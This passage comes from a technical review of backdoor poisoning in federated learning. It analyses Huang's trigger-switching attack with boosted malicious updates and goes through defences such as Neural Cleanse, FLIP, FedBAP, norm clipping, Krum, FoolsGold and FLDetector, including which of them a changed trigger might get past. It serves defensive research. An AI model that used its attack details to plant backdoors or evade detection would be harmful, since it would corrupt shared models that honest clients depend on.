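Honest clients' versions of the main task make up 94 of Huang's 100 tasks. They differ because Huang divides the data unevenly, so one client may hold many pictures of dogs and another hardly any. But none of them involves a trigger.

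The expansion gives a rough measure of how little of the training concerns triggers. The term that favours fast learning depends on how well the gradients of two batches from the same client agree. Each batch's gradient is an average over its examples, so this agreement is an average over pairs of examples, one from each batch. At a malicious client with 12% poisoned data, both examples carry a trigger in about 1.4% of pairs. Only 6% of clients are malicious, so such pairs make up about 0.09% of the total. If every malicious client has λ = 10, the malicious share of the total weight rises from 6% to 39%, and the weighted share of such pairs rises to about 0.6%. Poisoned examples may well count for more than these shares suggest, since their gradients are large while the model still gets them wrong. Even so, these pairs only reward learning the client's current trigger, and neither term in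 the expansion rewards the ability to learn a different one next.

Results on task diversity support the same conclusion. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) includes a proof that if all tasks are equal, meta-learning and ordinary supervised learning have the same solution. A follow-up, *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022), reports that when tasks differ only a little, models trained with MAML are as accurate as ordinary pretrained models with a newly fitted last layer. When Jiang and colleagues trained models to predict the next character in Shakespeare, fine-tuning helped very little, which they attribute to the task being much the same for every client.

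Averaging may give backdoors a little more influence than their number suggests. Charles and Konečný worked out where methods with local steps settle when each client's loss is quadratic, rising with the square of the distance from that client's solution. For example, suppose two clients train one parameter. The first has its solution at 0, and the second has its solution at 1 and a loss only a tenth as steep. Joint training settles at 0.09, close to the solution of the client with the steeper loss. With local steps of size 0.5, federated averaging settles at 0.09 for one step per round and 0.29 for ten. If both clients train to convergence, it settles at 0.5, the plain mean of their solutions, as in Huang's objective.

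More local training thus gives more influence to tasks with a shallow loss. A backdoor might be such a task, because poisoned examples are a minority of the malicious client's data. But the six malicious clients would still be averaged with 94 honest ones. If all the honest solutions were at 0 and all the malicious ones at 1, the mean would be 0.06.

### Features that a new trigger could use

The best reply to the argument from the mix of tasks is that a model can learn a trigger quickly without having been trained to learn triggers. An image classifier trained by many clients already detects edges, shapes and colours, and a new backdoor may only need to connect some of these features to a new label. A good classifier can probably already detect the strokes in text such as "KDD". Huang's malicious clients also start with letters and simple shapes as triggers, which might add useful features.

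There is good evidence that much of meta-learning works this way. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) tested whether networks trained with MAML change substantially on a new task or mostly reuse features they have already learned. Experiments that froze layers strongly favoured reuse. Nichol and colleagues expected joint training followed by fine-tuning to remain a strong competitor to meta-learning.

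For federated averaging in particular, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, prove a version of this claim. In their setting each client predicts a number from d inputs, and the correct rule for client i is a list of d coefficients

βᵢ = B · wᵢ.

The matrix B contains k useful directions that all clients share, with k much smaller than d. Each client also has its own head, wᵢ, which consists of k numbers. In the simulation, d is 100 and k is 5, so a new client that already has the right B must learn 5 numbers instead of 100.

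Federated averaging finds B without the server telling the clients to look for it, as long as each client takes at least two local steps per round. Every client starts the round with the same head, so the first step can improve the shared directions in only one way. That step also moves each client's head towards one that fits its own data. In the next step the clients therefore update the shared directions differently, and the average of these updates covers all k directions. This never happens with only one step per round, and Collins and colleagues prove that in some cases the error in the directions then never falls below 70% of its initial value, however long training goes on.

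Their experiments with neural networks support the algebra. They trained models on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, then fine-tuned them on new clients with pictures from the other 20. A model trained with 50 local steps per round did significantly better than one trained with a single step, and the same was true when the new clients had pictures from CIFAR-10. Both models took the same total number of local steps, so extra computation cannot explain the difference, as it might in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of local passes.

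The pattern is similar in language models. *Towards Federated Foundation Models* (2023) compared federated averaging with a single-step method, training on one collection of text and testing on clients from another. Federated averaging had a higher loss before fine-tuning (5.0 against 4.3) but a lower loss afterwards. It therefore adapted better even to a different kind of client, which weakens the objection that a new backdoor is unlike the training tasks.

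The proof by Collins and colleagues requires the clients' heads to vary in all k directions. For a given step size, the guaranteed number of rounds is inversely proportional to the variance in the direction where the heads vary least. If half the clients have a 1 in that direction and the rest have a 0, the variance is 0.25. If only six in 100 have a 1, the variance is about 0.056, and the guaranteed number of rounds is more than four times as large. If only one in 100 has a 1, as when a single client uses a trigger unlike all the others, the number is about 25 times as large as with the even split. These are bounds for a linear model, so they predict little about an image classifier. But they suggest that features useful only for triggers would be the last to appear, and that a new trigger would mostly have to rely on features from the main task.

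I think the reply makes it quite plausible that a jointly trained model can learn a new trigger quickly. It does not support Huang's claim to have improved on federated averaging, since the proof and the experiments are about federated averaging.

### Fast learning on a client and in the shared model

Even an excellent starting point might not make the attack much faster, because a malicious client can already run as many local steps as it has time for. Jiang and colleagues measured how well a client's own copy of the model adapts, and the client then uses that copy. Huang's attacker needs to change the shared model, where the obstacle is that averaging with other clients' updates dilutes the attacker's update.

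Suppose the server draws ten clients per round, the malicious client always returns the same backdoored solution, and honest clients do nothing to disturb it. Without boosting, each round with the malicious client closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the shared model and that solution. Call the initial gap D, and suppose the backdoor works once the gap is below some size s. The attacker then needs about

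ln(D/s) / 0.105

rounds of participation, where 0.105 is −ln 0.9. A starting point that halves D saves 0.69/0.105, or between six and seven. A client that takes part in one round in ten would save about 66 rounds of training, which is a real benefit.

With λ = 10, however, the gap closes in a single participation whatever its size. A better starting point then saves no rounds, though it does make the malicious update smaller and so harder to notice. Huang's boosting and meta-learning both reduce the number of rounds needed to close the gap, so stronger boosting leaves fewer rounds for meta-learning to save.

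Real networks are not this simple, and algebra cannot show how far a new trigger's solution is from the shared model, or whether earlier triggers bring it closer. An experiment could test this by starting with two shared models of equal main-task accuracy, one trained alongside several backdoors and the other by honest clients only, then introducing the same new trigger to both with the same boosting and counting the rounds until it works. Comparing Huang's rule with federated averaging would not test this. If η, λ and the local training are the same for both, the two curves should coincide except for chance, and if they don't, something other than the meta-learning formula must differ between the runs.

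## The original simulation of a trigger switch

Huang ran this comparison between the meta-learning rule and federated averaging, and the shared model learned the new trigger faster under the meta-learning rule. The two formulas are the same at η = 1, so the difference must come from something else in the runs. Huang's description is consistent with several possible causes.

### The set-up

The simulation has one server and 100 clients, six of them malicious. Huang divided the images using a Dirichlet distribution, which draws random proportions that add up to one, so each client holds a different mix of classes. Each malicious client poisons about 12% of its images. Huang trained LeNet, a small early image network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Huang also trained two deeper networks, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

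Each malicious client starts with its own symbol. Client 1 has a triangle, and the others have the letters X, W, F, N and O. In the second episode, client 1 replaces its triangle with the text "KDD". Huang mentions no change for the other five clients, so they presumably keep their letters.

Huang doesn't state how many clients the server draws per round, how uneven the data are, or which target labels the attackers use. The labels affect how hard it is to switch triggers. If "KDD" has the same target label as the triangle, the model only has to link a new pattern to a label it already gives for the triangle. In Huang's example of the fish and the dog, both the text and the label change.

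### The reported results

One experiment compares the symbiosis loss against a hand-set weight, without switching the trigger. Huang reports that the symbiosis loss gives higher backdoor accuracy "in most case" and keeps its advantage as training continues. Main-task accuracy does not fall much on any of the three datasets.

It is hard to tell how strong the hand-set baseline was, because Huang doesn't give its weight or describe a search for a good one. A badly chosen weight would be easy to beat. The symbiosis network also includes the retained local model. If the baseline clients overwrote their local models each round, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, the network's advantage could come mostly from keeping the local model rather than from the adaptive weight.

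Huang concludes that the attack is persistent, but does not describe a period in which the malicious clients stop attacking. In Lian and colleagues' terms, the experiment therefore measures exposure rather than persistence.

The other experiment introduces "KDD" and compares the meta-learning rule with federated averaging. According to Huang, the meta-learning version "quickly surpassed" federated averaging after the first few rounds and reached the same results in fewer steps. Huang plots only backdoor accuracy here, so the effect of the switch on the main task is unknown.

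Huang presents all these results as curves, with no table of values, and mentions no repeat runs. By contrast, *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), a paper on attackers who anticipate other clients' updates, reports averages over five runs and always plots the first random seed to avoid cherry-picking. Huang leaves further experiments to verify the algorithm for future work.

### What could have produced the faster curve

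The most likely explanation is boosting. Huang doesn't give values for the factor λᵢ or say whether the federated-averaging baseline also used it, but even a moderate factor would be enough to produce the reported pattern. In the earlier example, where each participation without boosting closes a tenth of the gap, halving the gap takes seven participations, compared with two when λ = 3. If client 1 takes part in one round in ten, boosting reduces the time needed from about 70 rounds to 20. Both curves would eventually reach the same level, as Huang reports, but the boosted one would reach it sooner.

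The server's learning rate, η, could have a similar effect, and Huang doesn't give its value for the baseline. With η = 0.5, the baseline would move half as far each round as with η = 1.

Chance could also matter a good deal, because only client 1 teaches the new trigger. With ten clients per round, its first participation after the switch comes after ten rounds on average. In two independent runs of the same algorithm, the waits differ by about nine rounds on average, so one run would usually have a clear head start. The version one hopes will win has about an 11% chance of getting the head start on all three datasets. Huang could have removed this source of error by using the same client draws for both methods, but doesn't report doing so.

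The experiment also doesn't test the claim that earlier backdoors prepare the model for new ones. Both versions train on the same six symbols before the second episode, and Huang includes no model without that training. Huang doesn't vary the amount of poisoned data either, although one stated aim is to learn a new backdoor from only a few examples.

### Later tests and the old trigger

No one appears to have published a replication of Huang's simulation, or a later federated experiment in which a malicious client replaces one backdoor task with another during training. Some of the nineteen studies of multi-client attacks that Lian and colleagues coded give different clients different triggers and labels, but none is described as including a switch. One of these attacks has "dynamic triggers" in its name, but the term refers to triggers that a generator produces in four parts. The benchmark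 by Dao and colleagues has no category for task-switching triggers.

Huang leaves open whether the triangle and the other clients' letters still work after client 1 moves to "KDD". *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) bears on this question and used a starting set-up much like Huang's, with up to eight independent attackers among 100 clients. Each attacker had its own target label and its own trigger, a 24-pixel rectangle of a particular shape in the top left corner. The attacks began after the shared model had converged.

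In one test, the attackers took turns, ten rounds apart. Each took part in a single round and multiplied its update by 100. Every backdoor's success rate reached nearly 100% in its own round and fell to almost zero by the next attacker's round. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the eight backdoors' average success rate was below 4% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 28% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

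Honest training alone probably doesn't explain all of this loss. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 attack with only one attacker, the backdoor faded at first but recovered to nearly 70% after 100 rounds. When seven more attackers followed, the first backdoor was below 4% after the same number of rounds. The later attackers may well have erased it, since strong boosting largely replaces the shared model with one a client has just trained on a different trigger.

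On Tiny ImageNet, the last of the eight backdoors still scored 99.3%, but main-task accuracy had fallen to 0.5%, the level of random guessing among 200 classes. The model probably gave the last attacker's label to almost every picture, with or without a trigger. Main-task curves after the switch would have ruled out this kind of failure in Huang's simulation, but the paper doesn't include them.

Continuous attacks preserved more backdoors, but the conditions strongly favoured the attackers. All eight attackers took part in every round, without boosting, and the server drew ten clients per round, so only two clients in each round were honest. The average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 77%, compared with 86% for a single attacker. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.02%, compared with 94%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the network was too small, or the classes too many, to learn the main task and several backdoors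 together. Huang reports good results for six triggers on the same dataset, but with a different network and with boosting, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

Liu, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Act in Collusion*, observed similar interference on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. Three malicious clients attacked at different times, each with a white block in a different corner and a different target label. When the model learned a new backdoor, the ASR of an earlier one often dropped sharply. The researchers attribute this to conflict between the malicious updates and propose a coordinated attack that reduces it. They report an ASR above 80% for every backdoor with that attack. Huang's threat model does not include such coordination.

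An old trigger may persist better outside federated learning. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) describes adversaries who poison separate parts of one dataset in turn, after which the model contains both the earlier and later triggers. But that training process has no averaging step and no honest clients who keep training without triggers.

In each of these experiments, a different attacker introduces the new trigger, so none reproduces Huang's switch exactly. Still, client 1 stops reinforcing the triangle when it adopts "KDD", just as an attacker who leaves stops reinforcing its backdoor. The triangle would probably fade, and faster with strong boosting. The five letters are more likely to last because their clients continue to attack.

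Huang also did not test any defences. Nguyen and colleagues tried norm clipping, which shortens any update above a set length, and it had almost no effect. But the attackers in that test did not boost their updates, so the server had little to shorten. Adding random noise to the updates lowered the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 77% to 56%, but also lowered main-task accuracy from 76% to 42%.

### An experiment with eight arms

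Boosting, the adaptive weight p and the retained local model could each speed up the switch in Huang's method. Testing every on/off combination of the three requires eight arms. The server uses federated averaging with the same η in every arm, and the outcome is the number of rounds after the switch until ASR on the new trigger reaches 50%.

| Arm | Boosting (λ) | Weight p | Local model | Closest existing method |
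|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | fixed | overwritten | data poisoning with a distance penalty |
| 2 | off | fixed | retained | |
| 3 | off | adaptive | overwritten | |
| 4 | off | adaptive | retained | symbiosis network without boosting |
| 5 | on | fixed | overwritten | attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues |
| 6 | on | fixed | retained | |
| 7 | on | adaptive | overwritten | |
| 8 | on | adaptive | retained | Huang's full method |

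Huang compared arm 8 with a baseline. If the baseline clients used the symbiosis network without λ, the baseline was arm 4, and the experiment measured the effect of boosting. If they also used λ, both groups were arm 8, apart from any difference in η. If they used none of the three parts, the experiment measured only the parts' combined effect.

Averaging the differences between arms 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8 would give an estimate of the effect of boosting. The effects of the other two parts can be estimated the same way. The individual differences matter too, because the parts may interact. For example, boosting also magnifies the gap that a retained model has accumulated.

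The runs should be paired, as in the work of Lian and colleagues, so that all eight arms share a starting model, a division of the data and a sequence of client draws. Without pairing, variation in how long it takes to draw client 1 would hide moderate effects. With five independent runs per arm and ten clients per round, this variation alone gives the difference between two arms a standard error of six rounds. Pairing removes most of this noise without requiring more runs. Twenty paired repeats on three datasets would take 480 runs, fewer than the 875 that Lian and colleagues did.

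The attacker's budget also needs to be the same across arms. Lian and colleagues define it by the number of malicious clients, their updates, the poisoned examples behind those updates, the weight of the updates in the average, and the number of trigger pixels. Boosting deliberately changes the weight, but everything else should stay equal, including the effort spent on tuning. The fixed p needs a proper search, and the constant that multiplies the distance term in the adaptive version needs to be chosen just as carefully.

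Triggers differ in difficulty, so half the runs should switch from the triangle to "KDD" and half from "KDD" to the triangle. The differences can be large even between triggers of the same size. In Nguyen and colleagues' continuous attack on CIFAR-10, seven of eight rectangles with the same number of pixels reached between 56% and 94%, while the eighth, a strip one pixel wide, reached only 27%.

The number of rounds to 50% ASR is a good measure of speed, but it favours boosting, because a strongly boosted update can pass 50% in a single round and the backdoor may be gone ten rounds later. The experiment should therefore also record the new backdoor's lifespan after the attack stops, along with main-task accuracy and ASR on the old trigger. Some runs may never reach 50%. Each arm's result should include the share of runs that failed, because leaving them out would make an arm that succeeds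 rarely but quickly look better than it is.

Boosting would probably have the largest effect. The adaptive weight starts near zero after a switch, so at first it should behave much like a small fixed weight, and the retained model can't help until client 1 has trained on the new trigger at least once. But with full boosting, client 1 might succeed the first time it participates in every boosted arm. Adding the adaptive weight or the retained model could then show no further benefit, so the experiment would also need a weaker level of boosting.

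All eight arms start from a model that has already learned the six symbols, so they can't show whether learning them first makes "KDD" easier to learn. Testing that would require the comparison with an honestly trained model described earlier.

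## What each kind of defence looks for

Nobody appears to have tested a defence against a change of trigger, so we have to infer the effect from what each defence measures. A few defences reconstruct the trigger, and after a change they may be working against a pattern that the attacker no longer uses. Most of the others measure a property of the clients' updates, such as their length or direction, and don't use the trigger directly.

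### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard method for recovering a trigger from a model. It relies on a backdoor being a shortcut to one class. Getting a clean model to classify pictures of every other class as "dog" takes large changes to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for "dog".

The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but no knowledge of the trigger. For each label y, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern covers it. An image x with the patch applied is

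x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

and the search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|.

The loss ℓ is low when the model f gives the patched images the label y. The other term, λ times the sum of the mask's values, keeps the patch small. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

This produces one candidate trigger per label, and the defender checks whether any is abnormally small. Suppose the candidates for a ten-class model have sizes 16, 55, 60, 62, 66, 70, 71, 75, 80 and 84. Their median is 68, and the median distance from 68 is 7.5. The smallest candidate is 52 below the median. Its anomaly index is that distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance, or 52/11.1 ≈ 4.7. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its candidate is small and has an index above 2. All six backdoored models in their main test scored above 3, and all the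 clean ones scored below 2.

The defender can use the reconstructed trigger to filter inputs, by finding the 1% of neurons in the next-to-last layer that react most to it and blocking any input that activates them strongly. The defender can also use the trigger to make the model unlearn the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images, put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass. ASR fell below 7% in every model.

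Both uses depend on the trigger that the defender reconstructed. If client 1 replaces its triangle with "KDD", a filter built for the triangle may miss the new text, and training against the triangle may not remove the new backdoor. The closest evidence comes from a test with nine white squares in different places on traffic signs, all with the same target label. One round of reconstruction and unlearning removed only one of the nine backdoors, but three rounds brought all of them below 5%. The nine triggers were present at the same time, rather than one replacing another, but the result suggests that a defence against one trigger can leave another untouched and that repeating the search is an effective remedy.

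Huang's six malicious clients could disrupt the anomaly test more than the switch does. If each has its own target label, which Huang doesn't specify, six of the ten MNIST labels are infected. The median candidate size then comes from infected labels, so small candidates no longer stand out. Wang and colleagues could detect at most three infected labels on MNIST. Reconstruction still worked when many labels were infected. When they infected all 43 labels of the traffic-sign model and then patched every label without first picking out suspicious ones, average ASR fell to 2.8%.

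### Reconstruction by honest clients

A federated server often has no labelled images on which to run this search, so *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) has honest clients do it instead. Each honest client reconstructs triggers from the shared model, stamps them on its own images, keeps the correct labels and trains on these images along with its ordinary data. The server then averages the updates as usual. The honest updates work directly against the backdoor, whereas ordinary honest training disturbs it only by accident.

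Searching for a trigger for every pair of source and target labels would be slow, so each client first finds one general trigger per target label and uses these searches to estimate how hard it is to turn one class into another. It stores the estimates and focuses on the pairs that look hardest, where training can increase the distance most. If it has more than five images of each class in a pair, it trains in both directions. At test time, the system also rejects inputs on which the shared model has low confidence, because the clients' training lowers confidence on triggered images.

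Zhang, Tao and colleagues limit their claims to static patches and leave "dynamic" backdoors to future work. They use the word in yet another sense, for backdoors such as reflections and combinations of ordinary features. FLIP should cope with Huang's kind of switch better than a single reconstruction would, because clients search the current shared model each time they take part. They can recover "KDD" only after it has entered that model, so their response lags behind the attack. The stored estimates could lengthen this delay, because a client refreshes them only for the pairs it works on. If the new backdoor has a different target label, some clients may keep training on the wrong pairs for a while.

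The mathematical guarantee in *FLIP* also depends on recovering the trigger. Zhang, Tao and colleagues prove that, for a model with one layer of weights, ASR must fall if the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one. Just after the trigger changes, the one clients have recovered may be nothing like the new one, and the guarantee would not apply until they recovered a close enough match.

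### FedBAP

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, also train honest clients against a reconstructed trigger, but they fix its position once. In their main experiments, training lasts 200 rounds and the defence starts at round 100. It then works as follows:

1. Every client searches for a small mask for each label, much as in Neural Cleanse, and keeps the smallest one that works on at least 90% of its images.
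2. The server averages these masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5.
3. Each client finds a pattern for those pixels that changes the model's internal representation of its images as much as possible.
4. In every later round, the selected clients stamp their patterns on their images and train the model to give the correct labels anyway.
5. The server gives this training more weight when the clients' loss on it falls, because a low loss means that the model has adapted and the training has less effect on the backdoor.

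In published tests on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data and 10% malicious clients, FedBAP reduced a fixed patch's average ASR over the last 20 rounds from 97.9% under federated averaging to 1.6%. Against A3FL, which re-optimises its trigger, FedBAP reduced ASR from 100% to 2.4%, while FLIP left it at 100%. Yan and colleagues re-implemented A3FL with reference to its original code, in which Dao and colleagues found an error that makes the attack look stronger. If the new version repeats that error, it may partly explain FLIP's failure.

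Main-task accuracy under the fixed-patch attack was also higher with FedBAP, at 90.0% compared with 85.8%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to more robust features. However, FedBAP's clients make ten passes over their data each round in addition to the usual two, so some of the gain could come from more training.

To find out which parts matter, Yan and colleagues replaced the optimised pattern with a random one. ASR rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, so a random pattern in the right place works nearly as well as an optimised one, and the mask seems to matter more than the pattern inside it. Without the adaptive weight in step 5, ASR was 97.3%, almost as high as with no defence.

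In the printed algorithm, FedBAP's clients compute the mask only at round 100. If the attacker later changes the trigger's pattern but keeps it on the same pixels, FedBAP would probably still work. If the attacker moves the trigger, the clients would be training against the wrong part of the image. The good result against A3FL doesn't rule this out, because an attack can re-optimise a pattern without moving it. Yan and colleagues did not test a switch of position or target label.

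Repeating the mask search would be the obvious fix, but each search requires every client to make 100 passes over its data for each label, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10, compared with two in an ordinary round. Several triggers at once could also be a problem, because each client submits only one mask. If 40% of clients find a trigger in one corner, 35% find one in another and the rest find a third trigger elsewhere, no pixel reaches the 0.5 threshold and the combined mask is empty.

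The adaptive weight also needs tuning. Against A3FL with 40% malicious clients, the backdoor tended to return when Yan and colleagues set the weight's step size below 3 (their default is 1), and main-task accuracy dropped noticeably at 4. A real defender doesn't know which attack is under way, so choosing the right value would be harder than in these experiments.

### A cap on the length of updates

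Norm clipping limits how far any one client can move the shared model. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, have the server replace each update Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M),

where M is the cap. An update shorter than M passes unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length M.

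Suppose ten clients take part in each round, and the malicious one wants to move the shared model by a distance of 1.2. The malicious client boosts its update to a length of 12 to cancel the averaging. If the server caps the length of updates at 3, it divides every number in this update by 4, so after averaging the shared model moves by only 0.3. The attacker then needs to take part four times instead of once, even if honest updates undo none of the progress. If it takes part once every ten rounds, the attack takes about 40 rounds instead of 10.

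This calculation doesn't use the trigger, so the server treats an update for "KDD" the same as one for the triangle and has nothing to relearn after a switch. Clipping might even hinder an attacker more after a switch, since learning a new backdoor probably takes a larger change than maintaining an old one. The symbiosis loss would add to the attacker's problem because it restrains the update least just after a switch.

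Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with one malicious client among the 30 in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Capping update length at 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but a cap of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise. The test was fairly demanding because the attacker knew the cap and could train within it.

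The right cap depends on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a cap of 10 reduced backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, but left backdoor accuracy between 60% and 70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise strong enough to defeat their attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

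### Comparing the updates in a round

Several defences change how the server combines updates, so that a minority of clients has less influence. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, where "Byzantine" means that a faulty or malicious machine may send anything. Both rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value across clients, while the trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

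For example, suppose ten clients propose these changes to one parameter:

−0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 10.

The ordinary mean is 1.03, almost all of it due to the last client. The median is 0.05, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is about 0.06. With either the median or the trimmed mean, a boosted change has little effect if honest clients' changes differ from it, whichever trigger it is meant to implant.

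The guarantees assume that every machine has the same number of examples and that they all come from the same distribution. Even then some error remains. If a share α of m machines is malicious and each machine has n examples, Yin and colleagues show that no method can get the error in the parameters below roughly

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

for a standard class of well-behaved losses. This is a bound on overall error in the parameters, so it doesn't directly limit ASR. A backdoor may need only a small change in the right parameters.

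Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. As *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) defines it, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious ones the server is prepared for. With n = 10 and f = 1, it uses the seven nearest. The server then adopts only the update with the lowest sum. Using only near neighbours prevents colluding clients from sending a few extreme updates to shift the centre of the group towards another malicious update.

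*Cronus* (2019) points out that Krum assumes honest updates lie close to one another. Uneven data can break that assumption, a problem Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe as a general weakness of robust aggregation. In Yan and colleagues' fixed-patch experiment on CIFAR-10, Krum's main-task accuracy fell from 76.9% with evenly distributed data to 44.0% with uneven data, while federated averaging lost less than two percentage points.

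MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates. It usually works better than Krum in practice, but it had no theoretical guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved it robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They bound the error in its estimate of the honest clients' mean update when some clients are malicious. Like the guarantees for the median, this bound does not involve triggers.

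The robust learning rate uses only the signs of the changes. According to Yan and colleagues, the server checks how far the clients agree on whether each parameter should rise or fall, and lowers the learning rate where they disagree. Suppose a backdoor requires a parameter to rise and the nine honest clients are split five to four. The malicious client can make the count six to four at best, which is still little agreement, so the server lowers that parameter's learning rate. Boosting doesn't help the attacker, because it changes the size of an update but not its sign.

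None of these rules uses information from earlier rounds, so changing the trigger doesn't leave them with outdated information. If the malicious update is larger or more unusual just after the trigger changes, Krum should be more likely to reject it. Using different triggers on different clients probably doesn't help the attacker against these rules either, because the clients' updates are less likely to lie close together or agree in sign than if they all trained on one trigger.

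FoolsGold is a likely exception. It assumes that malicious clients with the same goal send similar updates, while honest clients with different data do not. The server compares the directions of clients' accumulated updates and gives less weight to clients whose directions are too similar. Huang's six clients train on six different symbols, so their updates are probably less similar than if they shared a trigger. This could weaken FoolsGold even if no client ever changes its symbol. Client 1's switch from the triangle to "KDD" might add to the effect, but its accumulated updates would still include those for the triangle.

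FLAME groups similar models to filter out suspicious ones, clips the rest to a length that adapts to each round, and adds noise to the result. Yan and colleagues explain that the grouping and clipping reduce the noise needed to remove a backdoor, which also reduces the damage to the main task. DeepSight also groups models, but it looks for signs of what each client trained on, in particular how the update changes the last layer and how the model responds to random inputs. Neither method stores a trigger. A switch to a new target label might change which part of the last layer stands out, but DeepSight examines that layer again in each round.

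### Checking a client against its past

Of the defences, FLDetector seems most likely to benefit from a switch of trigger. It looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. The server predicts a client's next update from its previous one and from how the shared model has changed since. The distance between the predicted and actual updates contributes to the client's suspicion score, and the server then uses clustering to separate clients with high scores from the rest.

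An honest client's data and loss function stay much the same, so its updates should be fairly predictable. A malicious client that trains on a static trigger with a fixed loss may be predictable too. When client 1 starts training on "KDD", however, its objective changes abruptly and its old update no longer predicts the new one well, so its suspicion score should jump. The symbiosis loss could make the client look inconsistent even if its trigger stays the same, because the weight p changes each time the client takes part.

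The size of this effect is hard to guess. With about ten rounds between a client's updates, as in the earlier examples, predictions for honest clients become less reliable too. A switch also creates only a temporary inconsistency, so if the score averages over many rounds, one bad prediction may not be enough to distinguish client 1 from honest clients with unusual data.

### Testing for a backdoor with another task

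BackdoorIndicator lets the server test individual models without knowing the trigger. Before sending out the shared model, the server trains it on an indicator task, using images unlike those in the main task. It then measures how well each returned model still performs the indicator task. Training on a backdoor tends to preserve this ability, which ordinary training tends to erase, so a model that still performs the task well is suspicious.

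The server chooses the indicator task independently, so the attacker can change triggers without making that task obsolete. The test should work about as well for "KDD" as for the triangle if both interact with the indicator task in the same way. However, the test assumes that clients train the model they receive. Huang's malicious clients instead continue training a local model they have kept, which may never have learned the current indicator task. A low score from such a client would be weak evidence about whether it had trained on a backdoor.

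### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that an attack within stated limits cannot change the model's answer to a particular input. CRFL obtains certificates by clipping the shared model's parameters and adding noise. To classify an input, it takes a vote among several noisy copies of the model. Dao and colleagues class CRFL as a post-aggregation defence because the server clips the parameters after combining the clients' updates. Norm clipping instead limits each client's update separately.

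Zhang, Tao and colleagues note that such certificates cover only backdoors of limited magnitude. Within that limit, the shape of the trigger shouldn't matter, so replacing one small trigger with another would not in itself invalidate the proof. But an attacker who switches triggers has to keep sending malicious updates, and a longer attack could exceed what the certificate allows.

### What secure aggregation hides

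Most of these defences require the server to see individual updates, and Dao and colleagues assume in their benchmark that it can. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server see only the sum of the updates.

In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every parameter, which one client adds and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 7. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 35, and B and C on 20. A sends 2 + 50 + 35 = 87, B sends 3 − 50 + 20 = −27, and C sends 7 − 35 − 20 = −48. The server cannot work out any client's original value from these numbers, but they add up to 12, the correct total. If C is malicious and boosts its 7 to 70, the server sees a total of 75 and cannot tell which client is responsible.

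The table shows what this means for each defence. The last column is an inference from what the defence needs to measure.

| Defence | What the server needs | Can it work with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | shared model and labelled images | yes |
| FLIP | sum of updates | yes |
| FedBAP | averages of updates, masks and losses | yes, in principle |
| CRFL | shared model | yes |
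| Norm clipping | length of each update | only with added proofs |
| Robust learning rate | count of signs for each parameter | only if clients also submit signs |
| Median, trimmed mean | every client's value for each parameter | no |
| Krum, MultiKrum | distances between updates | no |
| FoolsGold | similarity between clients' updates | no |
| FLAME, DeepSight | individual models | no |
| FLDetector | each client's updates over time | no |
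| BackdoorIndicator | each returned model | no |

Clients could clip their own updates before hiding them, but a malicious client could skip that step. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within certain limits without revealing it. At the time, making such proofs efficient enough for federated learning was an open research problem.

Secure aggregation therefore affects which defences a change of trigger can threaten. Length limits and comparisons between clients depend little or not at all on a particular trigger, but the server can't apply most of them if it sees only the sum of the updates. FLIP and FedBAP remain available because honest clients carry out most of the defence, but they rely more than other federated defences on finding the current trigger. CRFL and noise added to the shared model are the main options that need neither the trigger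 nor the individual updates.

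## Experiments by attack authors: triggers recomputed during training

Researchers have tested triggers re-optimised for a single target label far more than task-switching triggers. Their experiments show how much an attacker gains by recomputing the trigger as the model changes, and how well some of the defences above work against it.

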